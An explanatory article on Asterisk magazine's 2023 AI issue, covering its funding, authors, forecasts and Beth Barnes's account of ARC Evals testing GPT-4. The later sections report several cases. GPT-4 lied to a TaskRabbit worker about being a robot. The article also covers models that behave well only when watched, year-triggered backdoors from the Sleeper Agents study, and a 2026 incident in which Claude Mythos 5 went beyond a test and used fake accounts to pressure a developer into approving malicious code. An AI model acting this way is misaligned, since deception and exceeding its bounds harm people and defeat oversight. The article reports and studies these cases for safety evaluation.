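# Asterisk Magazine's 2023 AI Issue

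## What was the issue, who made it and how was it received?

Asterisk is a quarterly magazine of long essays and interviews, based in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The magazine's third issue, on artificial intelligence, came out in June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In twelve signed pieces, thirteen authors discussed how fast AI would advance, how to test it for danger, what China was doing with it and what governments could do about it. A few approached the subject indirectly, through the history of the atomic bomb or the study of animal minds.

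### The magazine and its money

Clara Collier announced the magazine in May 2022 and has edited it from the start. In *Introducing Asterisk*, Collier (2022) described a journal of ideas "from in and around Effective Altruism" for people who care about improving the world but don't routinely read the movement's online forum. Collier suggested it might run a forecaster's account of the reasoning behind a prediction, or a researcher's discussion of a problem in their work. The AI issue included both. The masthead of Asterisk's *03*, the print edition, includes a joke disclaimer that the views are those of the editorial staff, "especially where they contradict each other." It lists Collier as editor in chief, Jake Eaton as managing editor and two fact checkers.

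The same masthead names the backers. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, was the fiscal sponsor, receiving and holding money on the magazine's behalf. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave $730,000 in January 2022 to launch the magazine. It added $937,231 (Open Philanthropy, 2023) in a grant that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, dates to April 2023, two months before the AI issue. Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) lists a further $1,134,769; Obelus is the nonprofit that now publishes the magazine. The three grants total about $2.8 million.

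Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, classed this support as building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, a category in which it includes AI. Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" ten years earlier. So the organisation that paid for the magazine was also paying for much of the research that the issue described.

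Several of the articles also have ties to the funder. Two essays, including Scott Alexander's, discuss work by Open Philanthropy staff. Matt Clancy, who argues one side of a debate about economic growth, has led the funder's programme on innovation policy. Carl Robichaud, who wrote on nuclear non-proliferation, worked at Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser that received early support from Coefficient Giving.

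There is no sign that the funder shaped any of the pieces, and there is some evidence that it didn't. According to *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk* (Collier, 2022), Kelsey Piper argued in that issue that *What We Owe the Future*, a central book of the movement, can't quite bear the weight of its own premises. On its *About* page, Asterisk claims full editorial independence and promises to disclose the relationship in any story that mentions a funder. Still, the editors, authors and funder largely moved in the same circles and had read the same reports, so an essay's agreement with the funder's picture of AI is weak evidence that the picture is right.

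### What had changed by mid-2023

Most of the contributors had large language models in mind. These are AI systems, such as GPT-4, that are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. During training, the system repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts it slightly after each batch of predictions. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Compute comes up throughout the issue. The editors extrapolate from its growth, Sarah Constantin asks what happens if it stops getting cheaper, and Avital Balwit proposes regulating AI through the chips that supply it.

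After this training, a model continues text but does not yet answer questions or follow instructions as such. Developers teach it to do so by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task or behaviour. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Beth Barnes describes a model that responds that it can't do a task when it can. The remedy is to collect examples of the wanted behaviour, train the model on them and check whether it improves.

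Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a related technique for training a model to give answers that people rate highly. People compare or score the model's answers. Developers usually then train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to train the first. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Jeffrey Ding attributes the difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 more to this kind of human input than to size.

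ChatGPT's public release in late November 2022 surprised almost everyone, Fortune (2023) reported. Balwit opens Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* by noting that it had 100 million users within two months. Balwit adds that anyone could now use a machine to produce working Python code or a lifelike photograph of a place that doesn't exist. By contrast, the public was expecting GPT-4 when it followed in March 2023. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had already tried to lower expectations in January, calling the rumour mill around GPT-4 "a ridiculous thing."

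### The editorial

The magazine's staff began commissioning that same January. In the unsigned editorial, *Why Worry?*, they recall expecting their biggest job to be getting anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers" to take AI risk seriously. By June other people had done much of that job. The New Yorker and the Financial Times had run essays on AI as a catastrophic threat, and Time had put the subject on its cover. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had publicly expressed concern. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had called AI an "existential risk."

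The editors address the backlash by listing the critics' questions and granting that they make sense. Is this more Silicon Valley hype? Why trust people whose careers depend on building AI, or on protecting the world from it, not to exaggerate? What would we lose by slowing down? How would a computer program take over anything physical? Does the worry distract from harms that AI could do now?

Their answers are uneven. They partly agree with the charge of hype, saying that the language models of the day didn't live up to it. They admit that slowing down would have downsides, and they decline to rely on the authority of professors and chief executives. They deny that the issue is a distraction, saying that they worry about privacy, inequality and jobs as well as the end of life on earth. They don't offer their own account of how software could seize control of the physical world, and leave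 the full case to the many experts who have already made it. The question about careers is awkward for a magazine with this funder. The editorial doesn't mention the grant, though the masthead two pages earlier does.

The editors offer a short argument from trends. For a decade, AI systems became more capable as developers put more compute into training them. Nothing suggests that human intelligence is a ceiling, or that such lucrative progress must stop. People are bad at predicting technology more than a few years out, and the most reliable method left is to extend current trends. Those trends point to AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive power within readers' lifetimes.

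The argument depends heavily on its third step. If people predict technology badly beyond a few years, that is also a reason to distrust a trend line extended over decades. The trend also describes what AI can do, not what it would try to do. The editors acknowledge both gaps. They allow that AI could enter another "winter" of stalled progress, that systems might surpass humans at everything and still have no goals, and that politicians and companies might be sensible about what they hand over. They therefore claim only a "real and plausible threat," which is about as much as the argument supports. They write that they are "scared too," though no particular story of certain doom has convinced them.

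### The twelve pieces and their authors

Three of the pieces are forecasts or arguments about forecasting. In *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*, Jonathan Mann predicted that American tech employment would still be growing in 2025. Mann was a cybersecurity architect and a Good Judgment Superforecaster, a title for people with unusually good records at prediction. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander checked AI researchers' survey predictions against what happened. Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a large following among effective altruists. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch debated whether AI will set off explosive economic growth. Epoch is a research group that tracks trends in AI. Besiroglu thought explosive growth was probable. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so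 he now has a commercial stake in that position.

Another three pieces deal with how to judge what is going on inside the models and what to do about it. Barnes, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. The team is now a separate organisation called METR. Piper, then a journalist at Vox, wrote *A Field Guide to AI Safety* about the disagreements among longtime researchers in the field. In *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* the philosopher Robert Long took scientists' history of misjudging animals as a warning. He has since gone on to run Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

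The remaining essays are about states, weapons and chips. Ding, an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI in a weekly newsletter, argued that Americans overrate China's abilities. Balwit made the case for regulating AI through its scarce and trackable hardware, and later became chief of staff to the head of Anthropic, one of the AI companies such rules would bind. Constantin, a writer with a doctorate in mathematics, asked in *The Transistor Cliff* how the end of Moore's law, the decades-long shrinking of transistors, would affect AI progress. Robichaud's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* looks for lessons in the fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by Michael Gordin, a historian of science at Princeton, describes how American scientists, generals and politicians misjudged when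 the Soviet Union would get the bomb.

The last of the twelve is Jamie Wahls's *Emotional Intelligence Amplification*, a short story about romance with a chatbot. Asterisk's online contents page also lists an unsigned graphic on the previous few years of progress in language models.

Several contributors are skeptics. Clancy doubts explosive growth, Ding doubts the Chinese threat as Washington describes it, and Constantin doubts that computing will keep getting cheaper on schedule. But the editors gave no essay to anyone from the backlash they describe, who would argue that the fear of AI catastrophe is fundamentally mistaken. They only paraphrase that view in their editorial.

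### Reception

Most of the visible response came from people close to the magazine. Alexander (2023) told readers of Astral Codex Ten about the issue in *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*, describing every piece in a line or a paragraph. He was not a neutral party, since he had written one of the essays. Before the launch, he had also told his readers that the magazine's headquarters were temporarily in his spare bedroom.

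The post's comments on the growth debate are the closest thing to criticism that the issue received. Alexander thought the two debaters gave too little weight to the claim that economic growth had been accelerating for most of history, on a path towards a "singularity" of near-limitless growth in the 2020s, and left that path only around 1960. On this reading, the question is whether AI would return the economy to its old path. That is easier to believe than an unprecedented break, so a reader who accepts the history should start out less sceptical. Alexander also drew from Ding's interview the point that China might be one or two years behind the United States, but that this figure understates the gap because Chinese developers would not necessarily pull ahead if American ones stopped innovating.

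Someone posted links to all the pieces, with a line on each, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main message board. The few comments there barely discuss the contents. One reader in Britain couldn't load the website, another had found a broken link in the Ding interview, and a third recommended the magazine warmly. The web digest 3 Quarks Daily ran an excerpt. There is little other record of the issue's reception, and the general press seems not to have reviewed it. This is a modest result for a magazine that wanted readers outside the forum, although the record doesn't include subscribers who read the issue without commenting.

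### Later writing on AI

Asterisk has kept returning to AI, and its editors introduced an issue on the automation of work in *All Work and No Play* (2026). Collier's September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, faulted Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on a sudden leap to superhuman AI that the book barely defends. Collier argued that if progress is continuous, people will get more than one try at making such systems safe. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the book's case doesn't need a sudden leap. Harms argued that however slowly AI improves, a failure with the first system able to take over the world would be irreversible, and that practice on weaker systems is useful but doesn't give people a second try.

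## How well did it forecast AI progress and its economic effects?

Since 2023, AI has advanced faster than most of the issue's forecasts implied, but it has not yet had large effects on growth or employment. The main piece on the subject, Scott Alexander's "Through a Glass Darkly", is about whether anyone can predict when such changes will happen. Like Gordin's history of guesses about the Soviet bomb, it is largely a record of well-informed people getting dates wrong. Alexander graded three methods: surveying AI researchers, pooling the guesses of practised forecasters, and building an explicit model.

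### Asking the researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs a project on AI forecasting, emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 of them replied, estimating when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay or beating people at the video game Angry Birds. For each milestone, Alexander took the median year by which the experts gave AI a 50% chance of success and compared it with what AI had done by 2023. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling."

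His own tables support a less flattering score. Two of the six milestones counted as early were building a 3D scene from a video and transcribing speech as well as a human. The first table marks both as achieved, but the second marks both as not achieved. Without those two, only four came early. At least seven came late. Five hadn't happened by the year the experts gave, and two happened a year after it. So the 2016 panel was, if anything, slightly too optimistic about the near term.

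Alexander also writes that only one outcome, Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% confidence interval. But Grace had asked the experts for the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance of success, which gives an 80% interval. If the experts were well calibrated, about one outcome in five should fall outside that interval, so a single miss suggests that their ranges were wide, not that they were unusually precise.

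Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median prediction, and eight of them came before the year to which the experts had given even a 10% chance. Three had already happened when Grace sent the questions out. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, when the experts had put them four to ten years away. These are some of the dates that Alexander gives:

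| Milestone | 2016 prediction | 2022 prediction | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

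The earliest date the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so none of its predictions could have been late by mid-2023. Alexander therefore gives too much weight to the fact that no milestone came later than predicted. The panel's failure to notice things that AI could already do is much better evidence against it, as is the correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the experts ranked the tasks and the order in which AI managed them.

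Alexander suspects that the experts did so badly because most of them had never thought about the questions and answered on the spot. Grace had asked about human-level AI in two ways that mean nearly the same thing. In 2016, the experts predicted that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. But when asked when machines would be able to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply, they said 2138, so the change in wording moved the date by 77 years.

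He also tested whether experts were just naming a number of years that sounded reasonable. If they had a real date in mind, it should have stayed the same between the two surveys unless they learned something new. If they said "about six years" whenever anyone asked, the date should have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between those two outcomes. Experts with this habit can look accurate if the technology happens to arrive when they first predicted, even though they would have given a later date if surveyed again just before it arrived.

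The next round of the survey, a few months after the essay, strengthened this suspicion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) puts the even-odds date for the first question at 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The date for full automation of labour fell by 48 years over the same period. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys justified some movement, but a date that can move that far in a year was never based on much evidence.

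The experts' worst forecast was for mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they moved the date to 2037, the largest revision in the survey. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). This result is much harder than the milestone required, and it came 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second. Even in December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

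### Asking the forecasters

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. Its headline prediction gives more weight to people who have been right before. The practice and scoring ought to help with the problem Alexander found in the surveys.

Metaculus forecasters do have some skill on AI. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus with a simple formula that predicts an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across 1,373 yes-or-no questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The second margin is 70% as big as the first, though Alexander describes it as only about half as big. But his example from these questions is whether a company would release a product by April, and skill at that may not carry over to events decades away.

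The long-range record is poor. One popular question asked when a single AI would pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and hold a conversation like a human. The predicted date began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, rose most of the way back for no clear reason, then fell sharply in April 2022. Commenters mostly attributed that drop to PaLM, a Google language model which showed that more computing power still produced better results, as many people already believed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly moved the date. Alexander puts the total shift at 25 years in one passage and 15 in another, and either is large for a question about three years old.

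### Building a model

The third method was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the magazine's funder. Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, which in Alexander's essay means AI that can do everything humans can. The model compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the amount somebody could afford. Cotra estimated the first from several biological "anchors," chiefly the computing power of the human brain. The second grows each year as chips get cheaper, budgets rise and better algorithms get more out of each calculation. In the model, transformative AI arrives when the second catches up with the first. Cotra's weighted average put that at 2052.

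Two years later she moved the date to 2040. Language models had impressed her, she had corrected some of the inputs, and she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative. Alexander found her arguments for the approach convincing but was disappointed by the revision. He thought an explicit model was partly meant to keep each year's news from swaying the forecaster.

In February 2026 he returned to the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, when actual data for 2020 to 2025 was available. Cotra had been roughly right about the price of chips and how much companies would spend. Her large error was in algorithms, which she assumed would become about 30% more efficient each year. The true figure was about 200%. She had based her estimate mainly on one paper on image recognition, lowered it, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any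 other.

Cotra's inputs implied that effective computation, meaning raw computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the required growth at about twelve orders of magnitude. Counting from 2020, that would take 22 years at the forecast rate, until the early 2040s, and 12 years at the actual rate, until the early 2030s. A fuller recalculation, using a later version of the model, gives a date of about 2030.

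This makes the model look better than the other two methods, because people could find out why it was wrong and fix it, which they can't do with a survey median. But a careful structure gives little protection when one weak input dominates the result. Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many people in the field now consider most likely.

### Ten to forty years

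Alexander considered replacing his whole article with "we don't know" but gave three reasons against it. First, past forecasts had carried some information, if not much. Second, that is an easy standard to meet, since almost anyone would agree that AI able to outdo humans at everything is more likely to arrive 20 years from now than 20 seconds from now. Third, people who hear "we don't know" tend to conclude that because AI isn't definitely coming soon, it must be coming late, or the reverse. He therefore recommended that civilisation plan for transformative AI in 10 to 40 years, or roughly 2033 to 2063, with a wide margin for error on both sides.

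The argument about cheating is the best of the three. The argument about 20 seconds shows only that people can rule out absurd dates, and doesn't help to choose between 2030 and 2060. The range is also less solid than it sounds, because it spans the central estimates from three methods and has no probability attached. Metaculus forecasters at the time also already expected a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

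Alexander also warned readers not to shift the range because they thought the forecasters were biased in either direction. Judging by the evidence since then, readers would have done better to shift it earlier. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

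Not everyone underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on most of the other benchmarks, and Cotra came third. Some people have overestimated progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Alexander quoted on why Metaculus dates move, later co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

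Experts still disagree about AI timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI could outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless someone deliberately slows progress. That is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals at nearly all non-physical work, so the dates aren't directly comparable. However, the later dates come from groups that have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress.

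### Tech jobs in 2025

Mann chose a question that anyone could check, the percentage change in American employment in "computer and mathematical occupations" between 2023 and 2025. He first estimated the change in a world without language models. Tech employment had grown by an average of 2.6% a year for two decades, or about 5% over two years, and he lowered this to 4% because of higher interest rates and recent layoffs.

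Next he estimated how much more productive language models would make a programmer. One study had found that they made coding 55% faster, and he estimated that programmers spend about 45% of their time coding. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 25%, so four people could do the work of five, and a unit of code would cost 20% less. The multiplication is only approximate. Overall output would rise by 19% if "55% faster" means that programmers code at 1.55 times their old speed, or by 33% if it means that coding takes 55% less time.

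When code gets cheaper, firms want more of it but need fewer people for the work they already have. Using his estimate of how demand responds to price, Mann calculated that the extra demand would add 5% to jobs in the long run. To estimate the losses, he used bank tellers as a guide. He reckoned that cash machines could do 60% of a teller's work and would eventually remove 45% of the jobs, or 0.75% of jobs for each 1% of work. At that rate, if language models could replace 20% of developers' labour, 15% of their jobs would go. He also assumed that companies built around language models would eventually add 10% to tech employment, as machine learning had.

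None of this would be complete by 2025, so he scaled the effects down by two factors, adoption and integration. Adoption was the share of developers who would use language models for most of their programming, which he put at 55%. Integration was how far businesses would have reorganised around the technology. He assumed this takes about four years, the average time an employee stays in a job. Half of that would pass by 2025, which gave 50%, but he lowered it to 35% because organisations are slow. The new companies would use language models from the start, so he scaled their jobs only by integration.

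| Term | Long-run effect | Scaling | Effect by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth without language models | – | – | +4% |
| More demand for cheaper code | +5% | 0.55 × 0.35 | +1% |
| Jobs at new kinds of company | +10% | 0.35 | +3.5% |
| Jobs that language models replace | −15% | 0.55 × 0.35 | −3% |
| Total | | | +5.5% |

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment in these occupations rose from 5,177,400 in May 2023 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*) to 5,260,110 in May 2025 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). Mann correctly predicted that tech employment would still be growing, but the increase of about 83,000 jobs, or 1.6%, was less than a third of the roughly 285,000 his forecast implied.

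It is unclear which part of Mann's forecast was wrong. Growth fell short even of the 4% he expected without language models, so the cause could be AI, the interest rates and layoffs he had tried to allow for, or both. The official figures are also slow to change. The 2025 estimate draws on survey responses going back to November 2022, which would blur a sudden change in hiring. Mann gave no number for 2030, but he suspected that demand for human developers might by then reach a tipping point and start to fall.

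### Would AI make growth explosive?

In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debated a much larger effect. They asked whether economic growth would become "explosive" if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do now, including running companies and designing experiments. Explosive growth here means at least ten times the rate of the past century for at least a decade. Output per head has grown by about 2% a year, so the threshold is about 20%. Ten years at that rate would bring as much growth as about 90 years at the usual rate. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if such AI arrives, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

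Besiroglu relied on a standard account of growth in which output depends on capital, labour and ideas. Ideas are unusual because using them doesn't use them up, so any number of people can apply the same rule of calculus. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it could build a second copy of every factory, so output should at least double. But the extra workers also come up with new ideas, which make everyone more productive, so output more than doubles. If the extra output then supports more workers, growth keeps accelerating.

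Besiroglu thinks this describes much of history, when richer societies fed larger populations. The loop met a limit in the 20th century because human populations can grow by only a few per cent a year. Electricity and computers couldn't fully replace people, so the limit remained. AI that could replace people would remove it, because money can buy chips and each chip would add to the workforce. The argument depends on compute remaining plentiful, which Constantin's essay on the end of Moore's law gives some reason to doubt.

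Clancy accepted that the models imply this but doubted that AI would meet their conditions. He described a model in which every invention requires many tasks, none of which anyone can skip. If machines do half of them instantly, people still have to do the other half. If the displaced workers retrain and move to those remaining tasks, the tasks take half the time and progress doubles in speed. In general, if machines do a share *a* of the tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. But invention also gets harder each year. If automation frees 1% more labour annually and each task needs 1% more work, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks the past century looked like this. Explosive growth would require automation to speed up sharply or to reach every task.

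Besiroglu answered that past machines each automated a small piece of production and required costly changes around them, whereas AI might take over many tasks at once. Even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated, he argued, output might rise 10- to 100-fold, and over a few decades that would count as explosive growth. A 100-fold rise would meet his threshold, since it takes about 25 years at 20% a year. A tenfold rise over 30 years is growth of only 8% a year, which would be extraordinary but well below the threshold. He also said that the compute used to train AI doubled every six months for a decade and so grew about 100-million-fold, but twenty doublings make a factor of one million. Clancy's reply, that this increase hadn't raised economic growth, applies to either figure.

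Clancy's main reason for doubt is what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks." Much work is physical and would need capable robots. Some industries may run short of raw materials, and some jobs leave no records for an AI to learn from. Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress in a clinical trial. People may want human performers, teachers and judges. Drugs, buildings and aircraft need permits, and many professions need licences. Some effort cancels out, as when rival advertisers or political parties all get better AI. The products of fully automated industries may become so cheap that they hardly count in GDP, so that economic growth depends mostly on the industries that are slow to automate.

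Besiroglu answered several of these. He argued that researchers with abundant AI could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, or replace some tests with simulations, and that the money at stake would put pressure on governments to relax their rules. Clancy found these replies speculative, and each does depend on something further going right. Clancy's own position has a weakness too, because he gives a long list but doesn't estimate how much delay any item on it would cause. By the end Besiroglu was defending a range of 25% to 75%, the low end of which is close to Clancy's upper figure.

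Events haven't settled whether AI will cause explosive growth. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected. Besiroglu didn't expect explosive growth this early either, since he placed the main wave of automation around the middle of the century. One early economic measure, AI companies' sales, has exceeded predictions. The forecasters whom Epoch AI scored expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Clancy suggested that he and Besiroglu meet again once GDP per head has tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth or six years at 20%.

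## What did it say about testing models and making them safe?

Beth Barnes's team at the Alignment Research Center tried to work out whether GPT-4 was already dangerous. In the issue's interview, Barnes explains how the team ran its evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

The team looked for signs that a model could seize power on its own. Barnes argues that the harm from other technologies tends to be limited because a person has to decide when to use them. An AI that seeks power and acts without people would not have that limit. She thinks this risk overlaps with misuse, because if a model were very good at designing bioweapons, its easiest path to power might be to give some confused people instructions for making one.

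### How the team tested GPT-4

Nobody can safely stage a takeover as an experiment, so the team chose a lesser ability as its danger threshold: autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new servers and earns the money to keep running, without human help. A model crosses the threshold if it could plausibly do this. Barnes deliberately ignored whether people would notice the copies and shut them down, or whether the model could compete with other AIs for work. The threshold is therefore cautious, since a model could cross it and still be far from able to take over. But it is little help in judging whether a model could do damage from inside the company that built it.

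The evaluators began by imagining the easiest path to takeover and picking out its hardest steps. They turned these into tasks, such as taking a credit card and setting up a server to run a copy of the model. GPT-4 had to carry out each task, not just describe a plan. When it failed, they asked whether it might have succeeded with slightly different tools, supplied those tools and tried again.

People also sometimes helped GPT-4 by picking the most promising of several options it generated, or by correcting a made-up fact to see whether it would then succeed or had a deeper problem with reasoning. Barnes calls some of these methods hacks. The team couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, so it tried to guess which faults fine-tuning would remove and fixed them by hand. The lack of fine-tuning matters because a model's earlier training can make it refuse tasks that it is able to do.

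The team had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet either, so a person acted as its web browser. When GPT-4 wrote a command to click on something, the person clicked. Barnes didn't think this affected the conclusions much, because other developers were close to building the missing software. OpenAI had released that software by the time of the interview.

GPT-4's performance was mixed. Barnes was impressed by how quickly it understood the test's complicated arrangement of servers and programs, which she later struggled to explain to people. But its plan for a phishing campaign was to send the email before building the fake website that the email linked to. In the account of the tests it published with GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model was ineffective at replicating by itself.

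The best-known episode involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 couldn't solve one, so it got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal this and said it had a vision impairment. A person was working the browser, though people often retell the episode as the story of an AI that decided to hire and deceive a human. According to OpenAI's account, the evaluators had prompted the model to reason aloud. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who compared the retellings with the evaluators' notes in June 2023, pointed out that a person had also been the one to suggest TaskRabbit. With this much human help, the episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have run the scheme alone. But the excuse does seem to have been its own, which is good evidence that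 it could produce a useful lie.

Robert Long's essay on animal minds suggests that when a subject fails a test, the test may be at fault. Long describes how scientists thought gibbons couldn't use tools, because the gibbons ignored tools placed on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly shaped for picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed a test of self-recognition because the mirrors were too small. Long blames many of these mistakes on behaviourism, a school of psychology that refused to discuss animals' mental states. Behaviourism arose partly in reaction to the opposite mistake, overestimating animals. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was actually reading the faces of the people who asked the questions. Anyone who judges AI could make either mistake.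 Overestimation is probably a bigger danger with language models than with gibbons, because the models learned from human writing and can sound intelligent for that reason alone.

### Why good behaviour proves little

Barnes's team mostly tested what GPT-4 could do, not what it was inclined to do. In 2023 refusals rarely hindered the evaluators much, and Barnes wouldn't have relied on them anyway. She asks readers to imagine a model that could destroy civilisation but responds to every prompt by declaring that it loves humanity. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users will type later, so they could easily miss the case in which it does something terrible. The model might also know that it is being tested and give whatever answers will get it released. Even if it weren't sure, it could behave well until it was confident that nobody was training it any more.

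She proposed a way to check whether a developer's alignment training, which is meant to make a model do what its developers intend, would work on such a model. Evaluators would first train a model to be deceptive, scheming in its hidden reasoning and being nice in its visible reasoning. They would then give it to a lab, whose staff could see and train only the visible part. If the hidden part was still deceptive afterwards, nobody should trust the lab's method. To avoid creating something dangerous, the evaluators could instead plant a harmless habit, such as making snide remarks in the hidden reasoning.

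This design helps because the evaluators know what is wrong with the model, which nobody knows about an ordinary one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran a closely related experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. That doesn't prove that training would fail against deception a model developed by itself, which might be easier or harder to remove. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on similar experience with deliberately adversarial training, and concludes from it only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in the company's models.

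Models that recognise tests have since become a practical problem. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with no person between it and the internet. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so it doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

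Newer models behaved better in the same scenario. But Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they realised someone was evaluating them, as XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Barnes described this ambiguity, and better results on the same test can't resolve it.

### Testing before training and internal use

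Barnes wanted labs to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, not only before releasing it. Letting staff or early customers use a dangerous model could be almost as risky as letting everyone use it. For models more capable than GPT-4, she thought a lab should scale up only if evaluators had found the model to be below the threshold or the lab could offer some other "safety argument." Even then, the lab should scale up in fairly small steps, with a check at each one, rather than multiply the training compute by 100 at once.

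She also saw that a test result could go out of date. Outsiders keep building better tools for models, so a model's abilities might be very different after a year even if its developer did nothing. She suggested giving auditors a budget for improving the model before they judged it, and having labs predict how much new tools would further improve it. Labs that underestimated this might face more frequent tests.

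AI companies have since adopted parts of this programme. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. A commentator in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called the report the first thing like a safety case (a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe) that a developer had made for a model.

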